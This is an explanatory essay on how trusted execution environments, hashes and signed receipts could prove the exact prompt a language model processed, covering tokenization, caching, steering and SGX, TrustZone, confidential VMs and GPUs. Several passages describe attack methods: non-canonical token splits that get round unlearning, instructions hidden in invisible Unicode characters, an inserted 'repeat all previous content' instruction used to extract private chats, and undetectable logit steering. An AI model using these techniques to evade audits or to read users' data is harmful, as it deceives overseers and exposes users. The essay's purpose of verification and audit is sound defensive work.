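# Trusted execution environments and proof of the exact prompt a model processed

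## Why a stored prompt may differ from the one the model read

A large language model answers a prompt, the text it receives as input. Companies that run these models keep logs of prompts and answers, and auditors, courts and regulators have begun to use those logs as evidence. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that isolates a program from the owner of the machine and signs a statement identifying the program the machine loaded. Cloud customers use TEEs mainly to keep data private on rented computers. Several research groups now also want to use them to show that a logged prompt is the one the model processed.

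Suppose a safety auditor wants to know whether a model helps people break into computer networks. The provider, meaning the company that offers the model, hands over a log entry. It contains a request for a program that would break into a firm's payroll server and, below it, the model's refusal. The entry could be false in four ways:

- Someone edited it later. The user's real wording got the program out of the model, and an employee replaced both the request and the answer before the auditor came.
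- The model received a different prompt. The operator, the party that runs the machines, sent the model a cruder request, collected the refusal and filed it under the user's original words.
- The serving software added text after it wrote the log. A hidden instruction to refuse every question about security went in front of the user's words, so the auditor learns little about how the model behaves without that instruction.
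- The request that matters never reached the log. The user tried six times, the sixth attempt worked, and the log holds the first five.

Providers routinely put standing instructions in front of what a user types, so added text need not be a sign of bad faith. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for attaching signed evidence to the answers of commercial model services, therefore distinguishes unauthorized changes to a request from rewriting that the customer has explicitly accepted. It also cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues that found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to be compatible with a provider's official interface, in use across 187 research papers. A researcher who uses such a service can log every request exactly and still not know what the service passed on.

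A copyright case in New York illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to settle a dispute over logs. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They ended up with a sample of 20 million conversations. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced more than a million of those chosen for the sample because it had kept deleting conversations, and replaced another 731,402 after a "processing error". MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejects this account and defends the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it spent on producing evidence. The publishers cannot find out who is right by reading the 20 million conversations more closely, because only a record kept outside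 the sample could show that a conversation is missing from it.

### Who needs the assurance, and against whom

The verifier is whoever checks the record, most obviously a safety auditor. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting on AI verification, names METR, Apollo and SecureBio among the outside evaluators and notes that they often see little of how developers work. If the model read something other than the evaluator's test question, the result describes a situation nobody meant to test.

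A user has a narrower interest in whether the provider passed on their request, unaltered, to the promised software. In the protocol of *Attestable Audits* (2025), the user checks the signed statement from a TEE before encrypting a prompt for it. Regulators get involved after the event, often long after. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) points to models in healthcare, finance, employment and public services, and calls for a chronological, tamper-evident ledger from which an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. A regulator investigating a refused loan would want to know what information about the applicant the model received.

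The treaty inspector is hypothetical so far. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a scenario in which a company declares each piece of work its data center does, in the form "at this time, this server produced output Y with model M from data X", with hashes in place of the raw data. The inspector must then verify that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the agreed rules, and that no work was left out.

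*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post about running an AI auditor inside a TEE, argues that the same procedural problems arise when METR audits a friendly lab and when two states distrust each other. That seems right about the steps of a check, but opponents differ greatly in what they can do, so a check that is more than enough against one may be worthless against another.

A careless provider may keep a faulty record without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, its software may write the log before adding the standing instructions, or a routine clean-up may delete entries that somebody later needs. The verifier then has to catch mistakes, and the provider will usually help.

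A dishonest operator wants to deceive and has full control of the software, so they can replace the operating system, read and rewrite ordinary memory, restart machines, reroute requests and edit any file. The usual motive is money. Gloria Z, for example, describes a service provider who wants to cut corners for commercial reasons. The designers of TEEs planned for this kind of opponent, especially a system administrator with unlimited rights, but assumed that this person would not attach probes to the circuit board. Cameras and locked cages make that assumption acceptable in an ordinary data center.

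A state that hosts the data center owns its cameras and cages, can reach the chips before the inspectors arrive, and has intelligence services. It may also have leverage over the chip makers. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that statements generated by trusted hardware inside an adversary's data center are unlikely to suffice by themselves against such a state. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires that neither tamper-evident seals nor the signing keys inside chips be the only layer of defence.

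### The tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and always turns the same data into the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor who records a prompt's hash can later check whether even one letter of the stored prompt has changed. Hashes can also link the entries of a log. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system called AuditableLLM, which records each update to a model in an entry that refers cryptographically to the one before it. Anyone who alters an old entry must recompute all the later ones to hide the change, and it can still be detected if someone outside holds a copy of the latest hash.

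A commitment lets a provider fix a value now and disclose it later. The provider appends a long random number to a prompt, hashes the two together and gives the auditor the hash. Later, the provider hands over the prompt and the number, and the auditor hashes them again to check that the result matches. The random number protects short prompts. Without it, an auditor who suspected that the prompt was either "yes" or "no" could hash both words and see which one matched. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing model services, has the provider publish a hash of the model itself at the start, which ties the provider to that model and keeps its contents secret. If a value was already false when the provider committed to it, the auditor's check still passes.

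A digital signature shows who vouches for a message. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. If a provider signs the sentence "request 17 arrived at 14:02", anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those words. If someone changes 14:02 to 14:03, the check fails. But the signature doesn't prove that the request arrived at 14:02. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft format for signed records of single model runs, states that the signature proves that the software asserted the claim but does not make the claim true.

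Public keys are numbers, so the verifier also needs to know whose they are. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain person or device, and a certificate chain is a series of them. Say an auditor knows only a chip maker's public key. The chip maker has signed a certificate for chip 42's key. Chip 42 has used that key to certify a second key, which signed the message. The auditor checks the signature on the message, then follows the two certificates back to the chip maker's key. Gloria Z notes that without the chain, the auditor would know only that some key had signed the message.

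The last term is the trusted computing base, which means all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the guarantee. For example, a small program that hashes every prompt on an ordinary server may be flawless, but the operating system can still overwrite its memory. The operating system therefore belongs to the trusted computing base, as do the processor and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones. "Trusted" means that the verifier has to rely on a component, whether or not it is trustworthy.

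A TEE is meant to shrink the trusted computing base. The processor encrypts or isolates the protected program's memory so that the operating system, the hypervisor and the administrator cannot read or change it. Early designs such as Intel SGX and ARM TrustZone needed purpose-built software, while newer ones can protect a whole virtual machine. As the program loads, the hardware or firmware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. A statement containing the measurement, called the quote, is then signed with a key certified by the chip vendor. In remote attestation, a verifier on another machine checks the signature and the certificate chain, and compares the measurement with the hash of a program that the verifier or someone else has inspected. If these checks pass, the verifier concludes that the machine loaded exactly that program. The chip, its firmware and the protected program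 remain in the trusted computing base.

Most customers of the largest model companies cannot currently request such a statement. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, Anthropic and OpenAI do not document an option to run their models in TEEs. Amazon and Google rent out machines with TEEs but do not offer the feature through the interfaces of their model services, Bedrock and Vertex AI. *Beyond Training* still rates the method as near-term because the remaining work is mostly integration, and estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. Gloria Z points to designs already in production at Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the smaller firm Tinfoil, which use TEEs to keep conversations private.

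### The argument in nine premises

Tsyrulnikov considers attestation and ordinary logs both necessary but insufficient. Attestation establishes which program is on the machine, typically at a single moment, but not what the model read. A log describes individual requests but is often unsigned. Neither ties a particular request to the attested program.

Tsyrulnikov's draft closes that gap with a signed receipt for each request, and lists four assumptions behind it. The hardware must measure and isolate correctly. The software must hash the data it really processed. The signing key must belong to the attested program, and the verifier must be able to check the attestation against the vendor's certificates. Receipts that the issuer never hands over fall outside the draft. Once the argument has to cover those as well, along with model runs that produce no receipt at all, it needs nine premises:

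1. The prompt record, the stored copy or hash that the verifier checks, covers the model's whole input, including any text that the user did not write.
2. The hardware isolates the code that handles the prompt from all other software on the machine, including the operator's.
3. The quote is genuine and fresh, and it comes from the machine that handled the request.
4. The prompt record is bound to that quote, so that nobody can attach a different record to it.
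5. Nothing changes the prompt between the moment the code records it and the moment the model processes it.
6. The attested code records what it should, and the measurement covers everything that could make it behave otherwise.
7. The hardware withstands side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) and physical attack.
8. The log is complete, and nobody has altered it.
9. No run of the model happens elsewhere, on a machine that produces no quotes.

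If all nine hold, the model processed the recorded prompts and no others. The first seven concern a single entry and support the claim that the model processed the prompt recorded there. The claim that it processed no other prompts depends on the last two.

Each of the four falsehoods in the payroll example is possible only if one of these premises fails. The employee's later edit goes unnoticed only if the record is not bound to the quote (premise 4) or the log can be altered (premise 8). A cruder prompt can be swapped in only if the prompt can change after it is recorded (premise 5) or the attested code makes the swap itself (premise 6). The hidden instruction is missing from the record if only the user's words are recorded (premise 1). The sixth attempt can be missing if the log is incomplete (premise 8) or if the operator runs it on another machine (premise 9).

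A verifier who gives each of the nine premises a probability of 95 percent, and treats them as independent, gets 0.95⁹, or about 63 percent, for the whole set. The conclusion can still be true if a premise fails, because the provider may have been honest, but the verifier then has to take the provider's word for it. The premises also aren't fully independent, since an attacker who physically extracts a signing key from a chip (premise 7) can also sign quotes for a machine that never handled the request (premise 3).

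The right probabilities also depend on the opponent. A careless provider does not probe chips or hide machines, so its auditor can focus mainly on what the software records and what the log leaves out, while an inspector facing a state has to defend all nine.

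## What counts as the exact prompt

The first premise requires the prompt record to cover the model's whole input. Whether it does depends on when the software makes the record, because a request passes through several programs before it reaches the model, and most of them change it. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a guide for engineers who train models, divides the process into six steps. The server receives a structured list of messages, merges them into one string, and converts the string into numbers called token IDs. The model takes in these IDs and generates new ones. The server then converts the new IDs back into text and sorts the text into messages.

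Much of the detailed knowledge about these steps comes from engineers working on reinforcement learning rather than audits. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Training can become unstable if the program uses slightly different tokens than the model did, so these engineers have had to find where the tokens differ.

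### From typed words to token IDs

A log of what the user typed leaves out the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), documents that search software fetched, and tool results, such as the output of a program the model asked to run. If the log holds only the newest message, it also leaves out earlier turns. The software normally sends these again with each request because a language model keeps no memory of its own between requests.

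Software often alters the conversation before sending it back to the model. Coding agents summarize or cut older history as a session grows, as NVIDIA notes. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), an account of a training framework called Miles, describes a loss that is easier to overlook. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the default software for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 removes any reasoning that precedes the latest user message. Some agent programs label terminal output as a user message, so every command result causes the reasoning before it to be removed. A log of the full session would then show an auditor reasoning that the model no longer had when it took its next step.

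Tool calls change because the server converts each one into a structured object and later writes it back out as text. In LMSYS's example, a call the model wrote without spaces comes back with a space after every comma and colon. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the developers of the widely used serving program vLLM, adds that the conversion sometimes repairs faulty code. The model's history then contains a correct call that the model never wrote.

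The chat template is the program that merges the messages into one string. It adds markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it, and some templates also insert the current date. According to vLLM, a single Llama model can work with several templates. Microsoft's documentation for its training tool Agent-lightning warns that different serving frameworks can turn identical requests into substantially different tokens. A stored list of messages therefore doesn't determine the string unless the log also identifies the template.

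Some servers truncate the string if it is too long for the model. Suppose an evaluator puts a warning at the start of a very long document and the server removes text from the beginning. Someone reading a log made before the truncation could conclude that the model ignored the warning, when the model never received it.

Finally, the tokenizer splits the string into tokens, which are common chunks of text, and replaces each with its ID. Take a short chat in which the user types "Greet me", the model answers "Hello", and the user types "Again". The system prompt is "Be brief". In a toy tokenizer, 1 and 2 are the markers that open and close a message, 5, 6 and 8 are the labels "system", "user" and "assistant", and 9, 10 and 11 are "Be brief", "Greet me" and "Again". Three more IDs come from an example by LMSYS: 3 is "Hel", 7 is "lo" and 4 is "Hello". The model happened to write its answer as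 3, 7. The second request then allows at least four different records, where the letters stand for hash values:

| Record | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | "Greet me" and "Again" | A |
| Rendered template | "Be brief", "Greet me", "Hello" and "Again", each with its label and markers, then the opening of a new assistant message | B |
| Token IDs, answer kept as the model wrote it | 1 5 9 2 1 6 10 2 1 8 **3 7** 2 1 6 11 2 1 8 | C |
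| Token IDs, answer turned into text and back | 1 5 9 2 1 6 10 2 1 8 **4** 2 1 6 11 2 1 8 | D |

An auditor who holds hash A can confirm what the user typed but learns nothing about the system prompt, "Be brief". Hash B covers the system prompt too, but the auditor can't use it to tell which list of IDs the model received, because lists C and D both decode to the same hashed string. A server that keeps the IDs from the first turn sends list C, and one that stores only text sends list D. The software also needs a fixed format for the IDs before it hashes them. If it ran the digits together, "1, 11" and "11, 1" would both become 111. Writing each ID as four bytes would prevent this.

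### One text, many token sequences

A tokenizer could split the word "Hello" at any combination of the four gaps between its letters, giving up to 2⁴, or 16, possible splits, depending on which pieces are in its vocabulary. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that this number grows exponentially with the length of the text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and joins them by a fixed list of rules, so it always turns the same text into the same "canonical" sequence.

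A model doesn't have to follow the tokenizer's rules when it writes, so its tokens can differ from the canonical split, which is the one the tokenizer would produce for the same text. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves that, for three common kinds of tokenizer, a sequence that becomes non-canonical stays that way whatever tokens follow. Longer answers are therefore more likely to be non-canonical. If a model departed from the canonical split at random once in 10,000 tokens, about 39 percent of its 5,000-token answers would be non-canonical, and their tokens would change when a server stored them as text and tokenized them again for the next turn. A dishonest operator can also feed a non-canonical sequence to the model directly.

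The importance of recording the exact tokens, as well as the text, depends partly on how much a different split changes a model's output. *Broken Tokens?* compared models' performance on the same tasks under different splits and found the models robust. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) sets out the ideal that a model's output should depend only on the string, however it is tokenized, and reports that models fall short of this ideal to different degrees in different languages.

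The more worrying case for an auditor is unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes non-canonical splits that get around it. For example, the string "The phone number of John Doe is" takes a different path through the model's internal computation when it is split in unusual places. An auditor who replays the logged text through the standard tokenizer might conclude that the model has forgotten the number, even though the original run produced it. The split probably makes little difference for an ordinary question, but an auditor checking whether dangerous knowledge is gone can't assume that.

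Text can also mislead the person who reads it. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts, but in UTF-8, the standard way to store text, the first is the byte 61 and the second is the two bytes D0 B0. A zero-width space takes up three bytes but is invisible. Unicode also has invisible "tag" characters that correspond to the ordinary alphabet, so someone can hide a whole instruction in what looks like an empty line. An auditor can therefore misread the prompt the model received even when the log preserves every character.

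Two prompts with different text hashes can produce identical tokens. For example, Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and some tokenizers convert both to a single form before they split the text.

### Inputs that are not tokens

Token IDs are only labels. The model first looks up each ID in a table to get its embedding, a long list of numbers that the later layers work on. The table is part of the model, and an operator who swapped two of its rows would change the meaning of a prompt without changing any of its token IDs.

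In many models, images and audio have no token IDs of their own. A separate network, the encoder, converts a picture into embeddings, and the software inserts them where the token list has placeholders. The list for a photographed invoice may contain several hundred copies of the same placeholder, whatever the photograph shows. A hash of the original file identifies the photograph but not the version the encoder received, because the server usually resizes or crops a picture first. Small print that the auditor can read in the original may be blurred in that version.

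Soft prompts are embeddings that a developer trains and places before the user's text to steer the model towards a task or style. They need not match any entry in the model's embedding table, so nobody can decode them into words. The record therefore has to contain the embedding values themselves, and the auditor can find out what they do only by running the model with and without them.

Caching raises a different problem, because the model may not process every token of the prompt in a given run. A model computes intermediate results, called key-value states, for each token in a prompt and uses them again for each token that follows. To avoid repeating this work, a server may keep the states for later requests that begin with the same tokens, which is called prefix caching. If a thousand users share a 2,000-token system prompt, the server can process that prompt once. The record for user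 500 lists the system prompt and the question, but in that run the model computes only on the question and reuses the stored states for the system prompt.

If the stored states came from the listed tokens and the same model, the result is the same as without the cache, apart from rounding. If the operator computed them from a different system prompt, the record is false even though the server received exactly the listed IDs. A server may also discard the states of older tokens to save memory, so the record lists tokens that no longer affect the answer. Auditors can ask the operator to turn off caching during a test. For ordinary traffic, the record could name the earlier run that produced the states. The verifier would then depend on that run's record and on nobody having changed the states since, which falls under premise 5.

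### Steering without a prompt

A provider can change a model's answers without changing the prompt. Before each new token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the server turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The provider can adjust the scores before the draw, which Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes as z′ = z + λs, where z is the model's score for a token, s is how strongly the provider favors that token, and λ is the overall strength of the adjustment. Say a user asks for accounting software and the model is evenly split between two brands. If the server adds 1.1 to the first brand's score, its odds roughly triple and its probability rises from 50 to 75 percent. Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model as it runs, before it produces the scores. Both methods leave the prompt and the model's weights unchanged,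 so their hashes still match the expected values.

Camargo also proves that nobody can tell from the answers alone whether a model was steered. Let P be the model's own probabilities and Q the probabilities a provider wants, where Q gives weight only to tokens that have nonzero probability under P. If the provider sets λs to log(Q/P), the steered model reproduces Q exactly, so its answers look the same as those of an unsteered model whose own probabilities are Q.

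The paper shows that secret steering is feasible but presents no evidence that major providers do it. The closest real precedent for such steering is watermarking, in which a server biases the choice of tokens so that software can later recognize the text as machine-made.

The statement "the model processed this prompt" is still true if the model was steered. But an auditor who reads a prompt and its answer usually wants to know how the model responds to such prompts, and hidden steering makes the answer weaker evidence of that. The record should therefore include the steering settings, listed separately from the prompt.

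### A definition of the record

The best place to define the exact prompt is the entrance to the model. It is the ordered list of token IDs that enters the model, after all templates and cuts, together with every input that doesn't come from a token and its position in the list. For the record to be usable, the software should store alongside it:

- a hash of the model, including its embedding table, its image and audio encoders and any add-on weights;
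- the tokenizer and the chat template, or hashes of them;
- the sampler settings, the random seed and any steering;
- the identity of the earlier run, if the server reused cached states.

Token IDs are easy to store, since 100,000 of them at four bytes each take up 400 kilobytes. Getting them is harder. vLLM 0.10.2 and later can return the exact IDs of the prompt after templating, but Microsoft notes that OpenAI's public interface doesn't expose token IDs, so OpenAI's customers have to get a record of them from the company.

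Providers that don't want the token list to reveal their system prompts could publish only a hash of it and show the list itself to an authorized auditor. Camargo similarly proposes a manifest for whole deployments, with hashes of the weights, hidden instructions, retrieval system, steering and sampler, which would let auditors check whether anything changed between an evaluation and public release. The manifest describes a service, not a single request, so the token list is still necessary.

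The original messages are worth keeping too, so the auditor can repeat the conversion. Miles already does this for training. According to LMSYS, it renders the stored messages from scratch, splits the new and recorded versions at the message markers, and compares the text between them. It accepts different tokenizations of the same text and tolerates small mismatches in what the model wrote, since models don't always follow their own template. Any mismatch elsewhere counts as a bug. An auditor could use the same rule as a first filter, treating an unexplained sentence in a user's message as a reason to investigate. An audit of unlearning would have to be stricter and compare the token IDs.

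The definition doesn't cover the type of chip or the other requests a server processes in the same batch, though both can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations. If an earlier run of a model summarized the conversation, the record contains the summary but not what it left out. The token list also doesn't establish who wrote each part of the prompt.

### Exact input and authorized input

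Venice, a service that resells access to AI models, offers an encrypted chat mode that runs on TEEs. The user's software encrypts messages so that only the TEE can read them, and Venice passes them on to it. Phala, which operates the protected machines, promised when it announced the partnership that neither its operators nor Venice could see a user's prompts or the model's output.

On November 25, 2026, a security researcher known as KTibow reported a way around that promise. Miller (2026) recounts in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Venice or Phala could insert the instruction "repeat all previous content" into a conversation and read the conversation from the answer. The TEE encrypts its answer with a key the user supplies, but that key traveled outside the encrypted part of the request, where Venice's server rewrote it every time. An insider, or anyone who broke into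 Venice's servers, could substitute their own key. Miller describes this as an opening for abuse and reports no case of anyone using it. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

Encrypting a message with a public key hides it but doesn't prove who sent it, since anyone can use that key. Venice's developer guide, *TEE & E2EE Models*, shows that an intermediary could also reach unencrypted parts of the request. These include tool definitions, which tell the model what tools it has and how to call them. The guide's sample code encrypts only user and system messages, so the model's earlier answers and the results of tools would also travel unencrypted. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, an audit by Bednar, who develops a privacy tool for Venice, adds that a gateway decrypts the messages and forwards the plain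 text through a router to the machine that runs the model. A record made at the gateway would therefore show the messages before the template and the tokenizer are applied.

A perfect record of the token IDs entering the model would include an inserted instruction to repeat the conversation, because the model did read it. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the user had written that instruction. In a court case or an inquiry into misuse, that mistake could put the blame on the wrong person.

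To show that the input was also authorized, the user's software could sign the complete, ordered list of messages, the tool definitions, and the key for the answer. The TEE would check this signature and reject any request that failed. The provider would sign its own additions, such as the system prompt, and the record would include which tokens each signature covers. This fits the AEX proposal's distinction between unauthorized changes and rewriting that the customer has accepted.

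Tool results don't fit neatly into this scheme. If a user asks an agent to read a web page that contains hidden instructions, the user authorized the visit but never saw those instructions. At most, the record can label those tokens as outside material and name the page they came from.

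## How SGX, TrustZone, confidential virtual machines and GPUs isolate inference

A token list is only as reliable as the program that records it. On an ordinary server, the operator can alter both the list and the program, so Premise 2 requires hardware that isolates the code handling the prompt from the operator's other programs.

These kinds of hardware differ in how much they can protect. If the protected area can hold a whole language model, the program that records the tokens (the logger) and the model both run inside it. If it can hold only the logger, the prompt has to leave the protected area before it reaches the model, which gives the operator another chance to change it.

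### SGX

Intel introduced SGX in 2015. It protects a region, called an enclave, inside an ordinary program. Intel dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop chips in 2021 but still offers it on Xeon server processors.

An untrusted program builds the enclave. *SinClave* (2023), a research paper on SGX, calls this program the starter and leaves it out of the trusted computing base. The starter uses four processor instructions:

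1. ECREATE sets up a control page with the enclave's size and attributes, such as whether debugging is on.
2. EADD copies in one page (4 kilobytes) of code or data and labels it as readable, writable or executable.
3. EEXTEND adds the page's contents to the measurement, which is a SHA-256 hash. The starter repeats steps 2 and 3 until every page is in place.
4. EINIT finalizes the measurement. From then on, no outside program can modify the enclave.

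The measurement also covers the layout. *MAGE* (2020), a paper about enclaves that verify each other, explains that each EADD contributes a 64-byte block with details such as the page's position. Loading the right pages in the wrong places would produce a different measurement. The operator can therefore build any enclave, but can't pass it off as the one the verifier expects.

Once the enclave is running, the processor blocks every outside attempt to read or write its memory, even by the operating system. Other code can enter the enclave only at points the enclave's developer defined. *Confidential Inference via Ternary Model Partitioning* (2018) notes that operating-system code can't run inside, so an enclave has to exit to have the operating system open a file. Interrupts also force an exit. The processor saves the enclave's state and passes control to the operating system, which may or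 may not resume the enclave later.

The operating system still decides when the enclave runs. It also manages the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into locations in memory. *Occlum* (2020), a system for running several programs in one enclave, treats those tables as untrusted. If memory runs short, the operating system can move enclave pages to disk. The processor first encrypts each page and protects it against changes, according to *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020).

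The operating system delivers the enclave's input, and this is the most important fact for a prompt record. If the user's request arrives as plain text, the operating system can change "Greet me" to "Insult me" before the enclave reads it, and the enclave will record "Insult me" without any error. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to designing protected model services, describes two options. The provider can decrypt the request and pass it to the TEE, but then the provider can read and alter it. Alternatively, the user's software can encrypt the request so that only the TEE can decrypt it.

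The first SGX chips reserved at most 128 megabytes for enclaves, enough for a logger but far too little for a language model. Current servers allow much more. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran all of Llama2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, inside SGX. They didn't have to rewrite the serving software because they used Gramine, a small software layer that stands in for the operating system. On a server with two processors, however, SGX presented the memory of both as a single pool, so one processor's data could end up in memory attached to the other, and the overhead rose to as much as 230 percent. A small or medium-sized model can therefore share an enclave with its logger, as long as the model runs on one processor.

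### TrustZone

Arm's TrustZone, which most phones include, splits the whole processor into two "worlds". The normal world runs Android and its apps, and the secure world runs a small operating system and a few trusted programs, such as one that stores keys.

A single bit, called NS for "non-secure", records which world the processor is in. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), a program switches worlds by issuing a special call, which moves the processor to its most privileged level. A program called the secure monitor then saves the contents of the registers, flips the bit and continues in the other world. The two worlds have separate physical address spaces, so address 0x8000 refers to a different location in each. Normal-world software can reach only non-secure addresses, while secure-world software can reach both. A faulty or malicious program in the secure world may therefore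 be able to do more damage than one in an SGX enclave.

The device vendor usually decides what runs in the secure world. In FlexServe, a research system for running models on phones, the secure operating system loads the model software only if the vendor has signed it. An auditor would need the vendor's help to add a logger to someone's phone.

TrustZone also leaves much of the protection to the device maker. The processor labels each memory access as secure or non-secure, but a separate controller has to enforce the label. On the Trusted Firmware mailing list, another participant told Nagal (2024) that Raspberry Pi boards lack such a controller and so have no secure memory. Memory encryption is optional, so someone who taps the memory chips may be able to read the secure world's data. The base architecture doesn't define remote attestation either, so the device maker has to supply the keys,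 certificates and signing software.

Two research groups have recently run language models in the secure world, and both had to solve the same two problems. First, the standard memory controller can protect only a few regions, and each must be one unbroken stretch of memory. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that clearing an 8-gigabyte stretch on a busy device took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation. Second, phones assign the neural processing unit (NPU), the chip that speeds up model calculations, to the normal world. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that without the NPU, Llama-3-8B took 164 seconds just to process a 512-token prompt.

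Wang and colleagues load each of the model's layers while earlier ones are computing, which hides most of the loading time. They also split the NPU's driver. The existing driver, with an estimated 60,000 lines of code, stays in the normal world and schedules jobs. A new one of about 1,000 lines starts the secure jobs and checks that the normal world hasn't replayed or reordered them. Compared with an unprotected version, TZ-LLM took on average 5 to 28 percent longer to produce its first token, depending on the model and task, and generated later tokens 1 to 5 percent more slowly. Wu and colleagues removed the need for one unbroken stretch of memory by having a small monitor unmap individual pages from the normal world. Their system generated tokens 3 percent more slowly on average than an unprotected one.

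Both groups used development boards, not phones. Memory would be tight on a real phone. Wu and colleagues found that a OnePlus 12 with 16 gigabytes of memory was already using 8.8 gigabytes right after starting up, and an eight-billion-parameter model needs about the same amount.

FlexServe's "response proof" comes close to what a verifier needs. After each answer, the secure-world software signs a hash of the request together with a hash of the response. Because the model runs in the same world as the signing software, the signature covers a request that the model software received. But the app that sends the request normally runs under Android. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has compromised Android can change the prompt before it reaches the secure world, and the proof will then be valid for the changed prompt. TZ-LLM instead aims to stop the phone's owner from stealing the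 model.

### Confidential virtual machines

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The operator's hypervisor supplies the virtual machine's initial contents, and a trusted component measures them before the machine starts. On Intel processors, this component is the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a special processor mode. On AMD processors, it is a separate security processor.

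Each virtual machine has its own temporary encryption key. A circuit in the memory controller encrypts data going to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Encryption alone wouldn't stop a hypervisor from replacing one encrypted page with another, so SEV-SNP and TDX also control where each page sits. With SEV-SNP, the processor checks a table that lists the owner and address of every page, while the TDX module manages the page tables for private memory itself.

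The hypervisor still allocates processor time and carries network traffic. Network cards and disks can't access the private memory, so the virtual machine encrypts its data and places it in a shared buffer that they can read.

An engineer can run ordinary Linux and existing model software in a confidential virtual machine, and Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to work with than SGX. But the verifier has to trust the entire operating system and every service on it. If the machine image includes a remote administration program, the operator may be able to log in and change prompts, and the hardware will treat this as normal use.

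*Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TEEvisor, a system that reduces the amount of code to rely on by recreating SGX-style enclaves within a confidential virtual machine. A small monitor at the machine's highest privilege level takes over the instructions that build and measure the enclaves. A logger in one of these enclaves would be safe from an intruder who broke in through a faulty Linux service. But if the model ran outside the enclave, the intruder could still change its input after the logger recorded it.

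Whether a model fits inside a trusted execution environment depends mainly on memory. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 models with up to 70 billion parameters under TDX. The largest needed the memory of two processors and took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than the average person reads. Companies that serve large models to many users therefore run them on GPUs.

### GPUs

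A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, processors and firmware, so a confidential virtual machine that sends a prompt to an ordinary GPU sends it outside the TEE. NVIDIA's H100, part of the Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU that could be included in the protected area, but it has to work with a confidential virtual machine.

NVIDIA has published few details of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents, open-source drivers and recorded traffic between an H100 and a virtual machine on AMD processors. They describe roughly the following sequence:

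1. The GPU starts and checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of its firmware.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and a controller on the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.
3. The GPU closes most of its control registers, and the protected part of its memory, to the host machine.
4. A program in the virtual machine checks the GPU's certificates, asks NVIDIA's server whether any have been revoked, and requests a signed report. It compares the report's measurements of firmware and settings with reference values from NVIDIA.
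5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to "ready" and give it work.

Data then travels through a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can read. For example, to send the token IDs for "Greet me", the virtual machine encrypts them in its private memory and puts the result in the buffer. The GPU fetches it, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it in protected memory. Answers return the same way. Both sides also keep a counter for each channel, so if the host copies an old message back into the buffer, the GPU rejects it.

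Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's controller but leaves the headers readable, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. An attacker could change those pointers to reorder, repeat or skip commands. The researchers call this a partial loss of integrity and don't report using it to alter a model's input. They also couldn't inspect CUDA, the closed-source NVIDIA software that sends prompts and model weights to the GPU. They saw it fetch the right encryption keys and inferred from this how it protects the data. A verifier therefore has to trust NVIDIA to protect the prompt on its way to the GPU.

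The H100 does not encrypt its own memory. Host software can't access the protected part, and someone with physical access would have to open the chip package and probe inside it, which would likely destroy the GPU. NVIDIA does not promise that the H100 can withstand this kind of attack.

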